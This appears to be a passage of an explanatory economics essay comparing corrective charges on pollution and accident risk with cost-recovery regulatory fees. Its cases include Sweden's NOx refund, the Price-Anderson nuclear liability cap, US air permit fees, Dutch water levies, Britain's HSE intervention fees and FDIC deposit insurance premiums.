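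Firms did not respond exactly as the formula predicts. A survey found that by 1996 energy-sector plants had cut emissions slightly more than would minimise their costs, perhaps because many were publicly owned. Pulp and paper mills emitted 336 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, above the cost-minimising level of 250. Energy is secondary for a paper mill, and its managers may have had more pressing problems.

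A Swedish plant has a strong reason to burn fuel more cleanly, but the refund returns the money to the industry as a whole, which therefore has little reason to produce less energy. This drawback is nearly the reverse of the problem with an average charge. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner put the resulting loss at only about 1 krona per kilogram of emissions avoided. They think the refund was worthwhile because it reduced polluters' opposition and so allowed a higher rate. The same design could cause a much larger loss in an industry where the main question was whether to operate at all.

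### What the regulator has to know

Swedish inspectors can read emissions from an instrument in the chimney, but no instrument measures the probability of a harmful event, *p*. The size of the harm, *H*, is also a guess, because the event may never have happened.

In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) thought this was the basic trouble with Pigou's remedy even for ordinary pollution. Regulators do not know how much damage each activity does, and much of the damage, such as harm to health, is hard to value in money. Even a perfect measurement of today's damage would give the wrong tax. Suppose each extra unit of a factory's output now does 50 cents of damage, but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right equipment. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a 50-cent tax would make the factory cut output too far. In the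 accident example, the equivalent mistake would be to keep charging $90 million after the firm had bought the precaution.

Baumol and Oates propose instead choosing a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in a river, and raising the tax on waste until the river meets it. The standard is somewhat arbitrary, but the tax achieves it at the lowest cost, because factories that can clean up cheaply will do most of the cleaning. They cite one case in which a uniform tax would have cost about half as much as direct controls. Sweden's charge resembles this method more than Pigou's, since it was part of a plan to cut national emissions by 30 percent between 1980 and 1995.

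The method works less well for rare accidents, because the regulator can't see whether the tax has worked. If ten plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident every year, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them will have one in the next 20 years. If all ten halved their risk, the chance would be 90 percent. After 20 years without an accident, the regulator would still have little idea whether the plants had reduced their risk. It could set a target for something it can observe, such as how often backup systems fail a test, but then it has to know how well the tests predict accidents.

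A rough estimate of the harm may be good enough. In the $100 billion example, the firm will take the precaution if the charge saves it at least another $15 million, and the correct charge saves it $45 million. If the regulator put the harm at $50 billion, half its true size, the firm would still take the precaution. But if the charge were ten times too high, the firm would pay up to $455 million a year for a precaution that prevents $50 million of harm, if it stayed in business. An error can also change whether the firm operates without changing whether it takes the precaution. If the regulator added $50 million to the bill with or without the precaution, the firm would still take it, but the plant that earns $80 million would close.

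Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) argues that a regulator who orders precautions instead of setting a price faces the same difficulty, because in principle naming the right quantity takes exactly the same information as naming the right price. With perfect knowledge the two would give the same result, but they differ when the regulator is unsure. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* explains that a price fixes what firms pay at the margin and leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quantity fixes compliance and leaves the cost uncertain.

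Weitzman's example of when to set a quantity rather than a price is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, which would be a disaster, so it would be better to order the planes. More generally, setting a quantity works better when the harm from a shortfall rises steeply compared with the cost of avoiding it, and setting a price works better otherwise.

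By this test, the formula for accident risk supports using a price. Each cut of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly probability prevents $10 million of expected harm, whether the starting probability is high or low. Because there is no threshold beyond which a little more risk becomes disastrous, it makes sense to let firms with cheap precautions reduce risk more than firms with expensive ones. That conclusion depends on treating harm as an average. If a country gives more weight to avoiding one enormous accident than the average does, or could not recover from one, a strict limit on the probability looks better.

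*Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) points out that Weitzman's result also assumes a probability distribution for costs and another for damages, and argues that too little is known about climate change to justify either. The same objection applies to any new technology that has not yet had a serious accident.

Weitzman also mentions a more practical reason to prefer rules. It is hard to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but easy to check which equipment the mine has installed. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that a safety valve is in place without knowing how much it changes *p*. For precautions that are obviously worthwhile, a rule is probably simpler than a charge.

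### Liability and safety rules

The charge in the formula applies to *H* − *A* because the firm already expects to pay *A* in damages. If the government charged for the whole $100 billion, the precaution would save the firm $55 million a year, so the firm would spend $52 million to prevent $50 million of harm. This error is small here but grows with the firm's assets, and a firm that could pay for the whole accident would pay for all of the harm twice, once through the charge and once in damages.

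Shavell argues that liability has an advantage over a tax because courts need less information than a tax authority. To hold a shipowner liable, a court only has to measure the damage from a spill that has happened, whereas a tax authority has to estimate the risk of a spill for each ship. Liability also rewards the shipowner for precautions that no official could see, because they make him less likely to have to pay damages. Liability fails when victims don't sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm or because it is too small to be worth a lawsuit. Shavell concludes that liability should apply in full, with a tax only for the expected harm that it misses. He suspects that a tax alone is better for much air and water pollution, where a unit of a pollutant does similar damage whoever emits it and victims can seldom prove its source.

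His model leaves out limited assets, although he notes that they have the same effect as missing lawsuits. Both can be included in one formula. If victims successfully sue with probability *s*, the firm expects to pay *sA* after an accident, and the charge should be *p*(*x*)(*H* − *sA*). With an even chance of a successful suit, the charge in the example would apply to $95 billion instead of $90 billion.

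Shavell assumes that the tax cannot depend on precautions, because they are costly to verify or because firms choose them after the government has set the tax. Even the best combination of tax and liability then leaves firms less careful than they should be, since only liability rewards care. In the $100 billion example, if the regulator can't see the firm's precautions, the firm's only gain from taking them is the $5 million saving on its damages, so it takes none. More information for the regulator or a larger *A* would help. The law could increase *A* by requiring the firm to carry insurance, for instance, provided that the insurer could see the precautions and set its premiums accordingly.

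The regulator should subtract damages from the charge because they are money the firm pays for harm. It should not subtract the cost of complying with a safety rule, because that money goes to precaution and does not pay for the risk that remains. If the law required the $20 million precaution, the firm would owe $45 million, the charge at the new probability of 1 in 2,000, with no deduction for the $20 million. Charging it $90 million would be a mistake because that would ignore the reduction in risk. The firm has to take that precaution regardless of the charge, but the $45 million gives it a reason to look for others that the rule does not require, and makes the owner consider whether the plant is worth running. Sweden combines rules and charges in this way, using the charge to supplement the limits in each plant's permit.

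### Paying to do harm

A plant's licence is what permits it to operate, and a licensed plant that pays no charge puts the same risk on its neighbours for free. Some people object that a company should not be able to buy the right to endanger its neighbours, but this partly misunderstands what the charge does. A government that adopts a charge can also still forbid things. Pigou was willing to ban some activities, such as adulterating food, and he wanted town councils to control building directly because no set of taxes would produce a well-planned town.

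But the objection is partly right where the risk is of a catastrophe. The formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion as equivalent to losing $100 million every year. Most people would not agree if the larger loss included thousands of deaths. The regulator could raise *H* to reflect this, but it cannot learn from studies of accident damage how much to raise it. The amount is a political judgement, and a legislature might reasonably prefer to set a maximum acceptable probability, refuse a licence to any plant above it, and charge the others for the risk that remains.

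The charge also provides no money for victims by itself, because the payments go to the government. The neighbours would still bear $90 billion of losses after an accident unless the government decided to compensate them. If the government saved the payments of $90 million a year, it would have $900 million after ten years, or 1 percent of the neighbours' losses. To compensate them in full, it would have to promise the rest from general taxation, and it would then be acting as the plant's insurer.

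## What a nuclear plant pays for regulation and what it pays for accident risk

The owners of an American nuclear plant pay an annual fee that funds their regulator. They also pay for insurance against harm to the public, may owe money after an accident at someone else's plant, and have paid the government to take charge of their waste. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the insurance. It settles in advance who would compensate the public after a nuclear accident and caps the total, so the owners pay nothing for the risk of damage above the cap.

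### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

In the 1950s, the general view was that no one would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owner of a large reactor must buy the most liability insurance that the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all reactors of 100 megawatts or more share the excess equally, including those whose plants had nothing to do with it. Each reactor's share is a "retrospective premium" of up to $158.0 million, or $165.9 million with a possible 5 percent surcharge. With 95 reactors in the pool, these premiums and the $500 million of insurance come to about $16.3 billion. (These aren't quite the same 95 reactors that pay the 2026 annual fee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder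 on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 94 operating reactors in 2025 and San Onofre Unit 1, which no longer runs but is still in the pool.)

That total is also the cap on what the owners owe. If the damage exceeded it, Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The victims would have few other sources of compensation, because ordinary property and liability insurance in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. They might also wait a long time for money below the cap. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the retrospective premiums in full would take nearly seven years.

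In return, owners accept all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, waive most of their legal defences. This arrangement worked well in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover available at the time. Claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the private cover, so no owner has yet owed a retrospective premium.

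A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. Media reports put the damage to the public from the three-reactor Fukushima disaster in 2011 at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at a single American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, which would leave at least $42 billion uncovered. The Japanese government had to lend money to the plant's owner. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, values one such subsidy at $3.6 billion to $8.0 billion a year.

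The government carries more of the risk of small reactors. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts owes no retrospective premiums and needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors could operate with one policy of at most $74 million. The required amount depends on the reactor's capacity and the local population density, so here at least an owner's obligations vary with how many people an accident might harm.

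### Five payments compared

The annual fee, which divides part of the regulator's budget equally among reactors, was about $5.9 million per reactor in 2026. The premium for private liability insurance is much smaller, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. The average across all sites was only about $1.5 million, because a second or third reactor gets a discount for sharing the same $500 million of cover.

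This premium is priced by risk, but only roughly, because insurers have too few claims to calculate a rate from experience and so use judgement. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), which treats nuclear insurance as a precedent for AI, describes how the insurers model the causes of accidents and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. It also notes that insurers tend to charge more when they are uncertain. A premium of $1.1 million would cover expected claims if the insurers had to pay the whole $500 million about once in 450 years at each site. The actual record is far better than that, which suggests that much of the premium pays for uncertainty, administration and profit.

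For many years the government also sold owners an indemnity, a promise to pay up to $500 million in damages. It charged $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, or about $90,000 a year for a large reactor. That fee would have covered the expected cost if the government had to pay the full amount about once in 5,600 years for each large reactor. The fee depended only on size, so careful and careless owners paid the same amount for reactors of the same capacity. The retrospective premiums have since replaced the indemnity for large reactors.

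The waste-disposal fee was one-tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or $1 per megawatt-hour. The Congressional Budget Office included it in the cost of nuclear power in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008). A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would have paid $7.9 million a year, more than the regulator's annual fee is now. In return, the government guaranteed that it would ultimately manage the waste, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power as Taxpayer Patronage*.

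The waste fee was meant to recover the cost of disposal, so it resembles a cost-recovery fee even though the money was not for the regulator. It may also have prevented some external harm, if the government used it to isolate waste that would otherwise have endangered people. But it did not charge owners for the risk of a meltdown. It was also a charge on electricity rather than waste, so an owner who got more power from the same fuel would have paid more.

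| Payment | What fixes the total? | What fixes the owner's share? | Does it fall if the plant is safer? | What would count as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's annual fee | The regulator's budget | An equal amount per reactor | No | Collecting more or less than the budget requires |
| Private liability premium | Expected claims, plus the insurer's costs and profit | The insurer's judgement of the site | Partly, if the insurer can tell | Misjudging the claims |
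| Retrospective premium | Actual damage above $500 million, up to the cap | An equal amount per reactor | By about 1 percent of what the whole industry saves | Misjudging the damage after an accident |
| Former government indemnity fee | A flat rate multiplied by capacity | Thermal capacity | No | Charging more or less than the promise was worth |
| Waste-disposal fee | The expected cost of disposal | Electricity sold | No | Collecting more or less than disposal costs |

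### What an owner saves by preventing an accident

The retrospective premium looks most like a price on harm, since owners pay it only after an accident and the amount depends on the damage. But it gives an individual owner very little reason to be careful. Suppose every reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. (The probability is invented.) An owner who halves the chance at his own reactor prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, which the Act would divide as follows:

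- The owner's expected retrospective premiums fall by about $830.
- His private insurance premium falls by $2,500, if the insurer notices the improvement and passes on the whole saving.
- The owners of the other 94 reactors save about $78,000 between them.
- The public, or the taxpayer if Congress steps in, is better off by about $419,000.

Most of the unpriced harm is therefore above the cap, but some is below it. The pool ensures that victims would receive up to $16.3 billion, but an owner deciding whether to buy a better pump does not bear the part that other owners would pay. To give the owner the full incentive to invest in safety, a corrective charge would have to cover the $78,000 as well as the $419,000.

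In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) concluded that higher retrospective premiums would encourage owners to install safety systems sooner. They also considered premiums that vary with a reactor's risk, which the Act does not use.

American owners monitor each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout recounts a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes the industry's success at policing itself to peer pressure, dependence on public trust and the threat of tougher regulation. Sharing the bill for accidents through retrospective premiums probably contributes little, because in the example above each of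 the other owners saves only $830 from one owner's improvement.

An owner has other reasons to avoid a meltdown. The company would lose its reactor and much of its reputation, and the NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site to pay for stabilising the reactor and cleaning up the site. These losses could justify many precautions, but they are far smaller than the harm a very bad accident could do to everyone else.

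### What the cap is worth

The usual way to value the cap is to ask how much more an owner would pay to insure against all the damage. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, that is the expected damage above the cap. If *X* is the damage a reactor does in a year and *L* is the cap, the value is

E[max(*X* − *L*, 0)] = ∫ Pr(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with *x* running from *L* upwards.

This requires estimating the probability of accidents larger than any the United States has had. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred it from what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and from the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. They fitted a log-logistic curve to these two figures, in which the probability of damage greater than *x* is 1/(1 + (*x*/*a*)^*b*). Here *a* sets how large losses tend to be, and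 *b* sets how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger.

They put the value of the cap at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised it to $7 billion in 1988. The cap rose more than twelvefold, but its value fell by less than two-thirds, because under this curve much of the expected damage comes from enormous accidents.

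In a comment with the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) showed that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts and so overstated the value by a factor of four to ten. Errors in the insurance data matter a great deal because the method uses premiums for the first $160 million of damage to estimate the risk of losses in the billions.

The Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies instead of premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia and inferred damage from an Energy Department model of a release at Limerick, near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. Its estimate was about $600,000 per reactor-year in 2006 dollars, which it warned was not precise.

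The office's $600,000 figure is hard to check because it doesn't match the published inputs. The office describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which works out to $15,000 a year, a fortieth of its figure. It may have included other accidents that the summary omits.

To compare the estimates with the annual fee, they need to be in the same money. Consumer prices rose by roughly 80 percent from 2001 to 2025 and 60 percent from 2006 to 2025. For Dubin and Rothwell, the starting point is a figure of up to $33 million in 2001 dollars, which Anthony Heyes gave in the magazine *Regulation* (2002). (That is about what $22 million in 1988 would have been worth by then.)

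| Amount per reactor-year | As published | In 2025 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $22 million, or up to $33 million in 2001 dollars | $60 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | A quarter to a tenth of Dubin and Rothwell's figure | $6 million to $15 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 in 2006 dollars | $1 million |
| NRC annual fee, fiscal 2026 | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |

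Grist reports an Energy Information Administration estimate of roughly $30 million in 1991 dollars, but the agency relied on Dubin and Rothwell, so its estimate is not independent evidence.

Part of the sixtyfold range comes from the misread contracts. Most of the rest probably comes from whether an estimate uses insurance premiums or engineering models. Extrapolating from premiums counts insurers' charges for uncertainty and overheads as risk, which overstates the value of the cap. Engineering models can understate it if they leave out accidents that nobody thought of.

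In *Regulation*, Heyes called both his own estimate and Dubin and Rothwell's unreliable at best, and said he did not think his was closer to the truth. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the real probabilities, and he thought it obvious that nobody does. His own guess was between half a cent and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that would be at least $39 million a year, several times the corrected estimate, so his figures are hard to reconcile.

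All these estimates predate Fukushima. The cap has changed little in real terms since 1988, so a new estimate would depend mainly on how likely a very large accident now seems. If a $100 billion accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor-year, the expected damage above today's cap is about $840,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $8.4 million. There is too little evidence about accidents this large to tell which probability is closer to the truth.

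### Is the cap a subsidy?

The Act subsidises reactor owners even if they never have an accident, because it saves them the cost of fuller insurance every year. Its defenders have sometimes denied this. In 1992 the economist Benjamin Zycher argued that there would be an actual subsidy only if an accident led to payments above the cap, which had never happened. Heyes replied that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed the car.

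A better defence of the cap is that most owners could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. Some plants belong to limited liability companies, whose retrospective premiums GAO examined in *Nuclear Regulation*. If one of these companies faced unlimited liability and no insurance requirement, its victims might recover only what it owned. Trout argues that compulsory insurance with a cap well above what a firm could pay is better. By this standard the Act helps victims, since few reactor owners could find $16.3 billion on their own. But the harm above the cap is still external, even though abolishing the cap would not by itself make owners pay for it.

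*Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that a liability cap worth $2.3 million a year could hardly affect the cost or profitability of a typical reactor. The Congressional Budget Office similarly found that even $6 million a year would add only 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant. These figures are a good reason to think the cap keeps few reactors open that would otherwise close. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because a precaution that costs $200,000 a year may be well worth it to society and still save the owner almost nothing.

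### If the annual fee equalled the value of the cap

The lowest corrected estimate, about $6 million a year, happens to be close to the NRC's annual fee of $5.9 million. Suppose the two were equal, so that each reactor imposed $5.9 million a year of expected harm above the cap and its owner paid the NRC the same amount. The fee might then seem to be a corrective charge.

The fee could put the right price on operating the reactor, but only if the NRC would spend as much without the reactor as with it. An owner who could not earn enough to cover the fee would close the reactor, sparing the public $5.9 million a year of expected harm. If closing it also saved the NRC $5.9 million a year, keeping it open would cost the country $11.8 million a year, and the owner would be paying half. The NRC's costs would probably fall by less than the reactor's full share, so the fee would be somewhat too low.

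The fee would not reward the owner for making the plant safer. Suppose new equipment costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of an accident, preventing $2.95 million a year of expected harm above the cap. A corrective charge would fall by the same $2.95 million, so the owner would buy the equipment. The annual fee would stay at $5.9 million, so he would have no financial reason to buy it unless it saved him at least $1 million a year by protecting his own property. Heyes similarly suggests that a government that wants to subsidize nuclear power should give the industry cash and leave its safety incentives unchanged.

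If all the owners installed the equipment anyway, perhaps because the NRC ordered them to, each reactor would impose $2.95 million of expected harm and still owe $5.9 million. The fee would then be too high, and some reactors worth keeping open might close. If the reactors' risks differed, charging them all the same fee would also be wrong for individual reactors from the start.

Nothing would keep the fee equal to the corrective charge. If a new study found that meltdowns were ten times as likely as previously thought, the charge would rise tenfold, but the fee would rise only if the NRC decided to spend more.

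Any effect the fee has on safety comes from the inspectors it pays for. Heyes thought that the Act made their work more important, because an owner shielded from most of the cost of a disaster is more tempted to skimp on safety. Ralph Winter, an economist who testified in a Canadian case about a similar liability cap, was confident that it made accidents more likely but would not say by how much and doubted that anyone could.

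## Charges that recover costs and also reward lower risk

A reactor's equal share of the NRC's costs does not fall when its owner makes it safer. Other public bodies split their costs among firms according to how much each one pollutes, or bill only the firms that break the rules. These charges recover costs and also give firms a reason to do less harm, so they are a harder test of the four questions than most of the charges a nuclear plant pays.

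### Air permits in the United States

Under Title V of the Clean Air Act, large sources of air pollution need an operating permit, usually from their state. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page *Fees*, their fees must cover all reasonable costs of the permit programme. The EPA presumes that a state collects enough if it charges at least a minimum rate per ton, which started at $25 in 1989 and rises with consumer prices. *Calculation of the Part 70 Presumptive Minimum Fee* (Sugerik, 2025) puts that minimum at $65.38 for the year to August 2026. Where the EPA runs the programme itself, its 2026 rate is $67.62 per ton (Sugerik, 2025, *Calculation of the Annual Part 71 Fee for Calendar Year 2026*).

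The regulator's costs determine the total charged, and each plant's share depends on how much it pollutes. The federal rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, uses a plant's actual emissions, taking account of its operating hours, production and control equipment. A plant that installs a better filter therefore pays less because its emissions are lower.

If a state spends $5 million a year on its permit programme and its plants emit 100,000 tons a year, it must charge $50 a ton to recover its costs. A plant that emits 1,000 tons owes $50,000. If that plant alone cuts its emissions to 500 tons, the rate rises to $50.25 and its bill falls to about $25,100. It keeps nearly all of the saving, and the other plants make up the difference. But if all the plants halve their emissions and the programme still costs $5 million, the rate rises to $100 a ton and every plant pays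 as much as before. A plant that still emitted 1,000 tons while the others halved theirs would owe about $100,000, although each ton would do no more damage than before.

States adjust their rates for reasons like these. West Virginia's rate for fiscal 2026 is $30.64 a ton, which *Title V Operating Fee for FY2026* (Grose 2025) derives from programme costs of about $5.2 million. The state's 172 permitted plants also owe a base fee of $5,000 each, whatever they emit. The state would normally have raised the rate with inflation, but it waived the increase because its air pollution fund held more than 110 percent of the programme's costs. Having enough money to run the programme is a sensible reason to hold down a cost-recovery fee, but not a charge meant to price the harm from pollution.

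The rates are also very low for a price on harm. Sweden's charge of 50 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides comes to roughly $5,000 a ton, more than 70 times the EPA's rate. The EPA's presumptive minimum is also the same per ton for every pollutant that counts towards the fee, however harmful.

Auditors of these fees look for spending errors. EPA's *FY25 MoDNR Title V Operating Permit Fee Evaluation Report* (2025) found that Missouri had passed $49,500 of fee money to two regional councils for work that did not qualify as part of the permit programme.

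### Dutch water levies

Dutch water boards, the regional authorities that manage dykes, waterways and sewage treatment, have charged for water pollution since 1970. *The Role of Effluent Charges in Dutch Water Quality Policy* explains that the formal purpose was to pay for reducing the effects of pollution rather than to discourage pollution. The boards share out the cost according to "pollution units". One unit is roughly the waste one person produces, and for practical purposes equals 54 grams a day of biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria use to break down the waste. A household is charged for a standard three units, or one if a person lives alone, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Anti-pollution levy* (2008). Small firms also pay a fixed amount, but larger firms pay according to how much they pollute.

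Vollebergh and Dijk (2017) report in *Taxes and fees of regional water authorities in the Netherlands* that total emissions then fell sharply until about 2000, while the waste that treatment plants handled rose from 13 million to 22 million units. They attribute much of the change to firms that built their own treatment plants to avoid the levy. Direct discharges into surface water have become so rare that the separate levy on them now raises only about €10 million a year, compared with €1.3 billion from the levy on waste water that goes to treatment.

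Vollebergh and Dijk call their evidence "key correlations", and it cannot show how much of the improvement the levy's incentive caused. The boards spent the revenue on treatment, which would have made rivers cleaner even if no factory had changed anything.

*A comparison of the effectiveness of incentives and directives* (1988), by the policy researcher Hans Bressers, examined the incentive more directly. It combines three statistical analyses with two expert assessments and concludes that the charges had "a very remarkable effect" on industrial polluters. Čiháková Aguilar (2008), in *Political-Economic Factors Influencing the Quality of Water Resources*, summarises a related Bressers article with statistical analyses covering 1975 to 1980. Administrators from the regional boards thought the charges had the greatest influence, but also credited permits, inspections, the courts, informal negotiation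 and the promotion of new technology.

The statistics and the experts agree, which helps, but neither fully isolates the effect of the levy. The government kept regulating factories directly, so they faced permits and charges at the same time. The study period also began five years after the levy did, which rules out a simple comparison of factories before and after. Levy rates vary a great deal between regions, partly because treatment costs do, so a researcher could check whether factories cleaned up more where the rate was higher. But a board with expensive treatment plants may also have enforced its permits more strictly. The administrators worked for the bodies that collected the levy, which may have biased their view of its effect.

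The levy probably caused a good part of the reduction, though how large a part is much less certain. Factory owners built treatment plants to avoid paying it, and the experts who also dealt with the permits still ranked the levy first.

A cost-recovery levy of this sort can come close to a corrective charge. If a public plant removes all the harm from a factory's waste, the only cost the factory still imposes on other people is the cost of treatment. But the levy spreads the whole cost of the plant over all the units it treats, while treating one more unit may add very little to that cost. Suppose a treatment plant costs €10 million a year, of which €8 million is fixed, and handles 200,000 units. The levy is €50 a unit, but treating another unit costs only €10. A factory with 20,000 units that can treat its own waste for €30 a unit will do so, spending €600,000 to avoid €1 million in levies.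 The water board saves only €200,000, so the country as a whole is €400,000 worse off, and the levy on everyone else rises to about €54 a unit.

Over a longer period, the board might avoid building its next treatment plant, which would make the factory's decision look much better. The EEA, the European Union's environment agency, found in its country studies that water pollution levies and similar incentives had reduced the need for treatment capacity. The levy differs from the American permit fee because some of the cost it has to recover eventually disappears when Dutch firms pollute less.

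The base of a charge also affects which kinds of pollution decrease. Oxygen demand is a reasonable way to divide the cost of a sewage works but a poor guide to how poisonous the waste is. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Surface water concentration of harmful industrial substances barely improved in 12 years* (March 2026) reported little progress on industrial substances that can harm people, animals and plants. The Court raised concerns about permits and discharges, and its finding does not show whether the levy worked. But the large reductions of earlier decades were in the pollution that the boards measured and charged for.

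### Billing firms that break safety law

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, runs a scheme called "fee for intervention". Since October 2012, employers in "material breach" of health and safety law have had to pay for the time HSE spends on the case. HSE charges nothing to employers that inspectors find to be obeying the law. The bill covers the whole of the original visit, as well as reports, specialist advice and any enforcement action (HSE, *What is fee for intervention?*). The rate is £188 an hour from April 1, 2026 (HSE 2026), so a ten-hour case costs the employer £1,880.

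HSE sets the amount of this charge by its own costs, even though the condition for paying it resembles that of a fine. The British Safety Council's *Fee for intervention goes up 20 per cent* reported that HSE raised the rate by almost 20 percent in 2019 because it had been recovering too little and prices had gone up. HSE's other hourly rates also show that danger has little to do with the amount, since it charges £149 for regulating explosives and £253 for regulating wind and marine energy.

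The charge gives a firm some reason to obey the law. If the firm thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that inspectors will visit and find a breach that leads to a £1,880 charge, complying saves it an average of £94 a year. The probability is invented, and a court may also impose a much larger fine. But a firm that already complies saves nothing by becoming safer still, and a firm with a dangerous machine that inspectors spot at once may owe less than a firm with a minor problem that takes days to sort out. If every employer in Britain obeyed the law, the scheme would raise no money, and someone else would have to pay for inspections.

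### Why a full price includes the regulator's costs

There is an economic case for billing offenders this way. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1992; working paper 1990) found that a fine should cover the harm and only those enforcement costs that the offender causes.

Call the harm *h*, the probability that the state catches a polluter *q*, and the cost of fining him *k*. He pollutes if he gains more from it than the fine he expects to pay, which is *q* times the fine. But his pollution costs other people *h* + *qk*, the harm plus the expected cost of fining him, so society is better off if he pollutes only when he gains more than that. The two conditions match when the fine is

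*h*/*q* + *k*.

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the state has a 50 percent chance of catching him, and fining him costs the state $3,000. The best fine is $23,000, so he expects to pay $11,500, which equals the harm plus the state's expected enforcement cost of $1,500.

The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as testing the water in a lake, which the state would pay for whether or not this polluter dumped anything. It includes the cost of investigating the polluter, and if only a third of investigations end in a fine, each fine should include three times the cost of an investigation. HSE bills a firm only for the firm's own case, which by this reasoning is too little if many of HSE's investigations end without a bill.

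The argument also applies to a licensed plant that obeys the rules, as long as its operation creates the inspectors' work. The imaginary chemical plant was billed $300,000 for inspectors' time and $200,000 for the risk to its neighbours. If the inspectors would otherwise have done equally useful work elsewhere, their time is a cost that the plant imposes on other people. The full price of running the plant is then $500,000, and the government can charge both bills instead of choosing between them. The pressure valve, which reduced expected harm by $100,000 and inspection costs by $15,000, should save the owner $115,000.

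But cost recovery may be a small part of the right charge. In the $23,000 example, a state that recovered only its expected enforcement costs would charge 13 percent of the right amount. The argument also doesn't justify everything that regulators recover. Much of an agency's spending on research and general rules is fixed, like the cost of the lake tests, and so are some of the overheads in an hourly nuclear fee. One plant's decision to operate does not cause these costs, though there may be good reasons for the industry to pay them rather than taxpayers. The formula also assumes that the state's spending is worthwhile. A regulator can bill for 50 wasted hours, but the plant's owner can do nothing useful about that cost.

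Polinsky and Shavell add that including the cost of enforcement in a fine does not change what the polluter pays once the harm is so large that the best fine would already take everything he owns. This limit matters for large accidents.

Their work also implies that a firm emitting *x* tons, each doing harm *h*, should pay *hx* + *k*, a price for each ton plus a flat amount for the cost of dealing with the firm. A single rate per ton cannot both price the harm and cover that flat cost. West Virginia's combination of a base fee and a rate per ton has this structure, but both parts pay for the regulator and neither prices the harm.

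### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors when an American bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. The banks' payments are closer to a risk-priced premium than to a fee for supervision. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, established community banks start from annual rates between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent), depending on a formula that uses financial data and supervisors' ratings. At those rates, a bank charged on $1 billion would pay between $500,000 and $3.2 million a year.

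The general level of the rates, however, depends on the size of the fund. By law the fund should hold at least 1.35 percent of insured deposits, and the FDIC has a long-term target of 2 percent. The fund fell below the legal minimum in 2020. Mitchell (2022), in *Final Rule on Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates*, recommended adding 2 basis points to the rates from 2023 to make the fund more likely to recover by the legal deadline of September 2028. By June 2025 the fund was back to 1.36 percent of insured deposits, and RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025) notes that slow growth in deposits had helped. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lowering the rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

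For a small bank with an assessment base of $1 billion, either change raises or lowers the bill by $200,000, whether the bank is the safest in the country or the riskiest. The $2.7 million gap between the safest and riskiest banks' bills stays the same. The formula therefore rewards a bank for reducing its risk, while the condition of the fund raises or lowers all banks' bills together. If deposits grew quickly, the reserve ratio would fall and the FDIC might have to raise every bank's rate, even though no bank had become more likely to fail.

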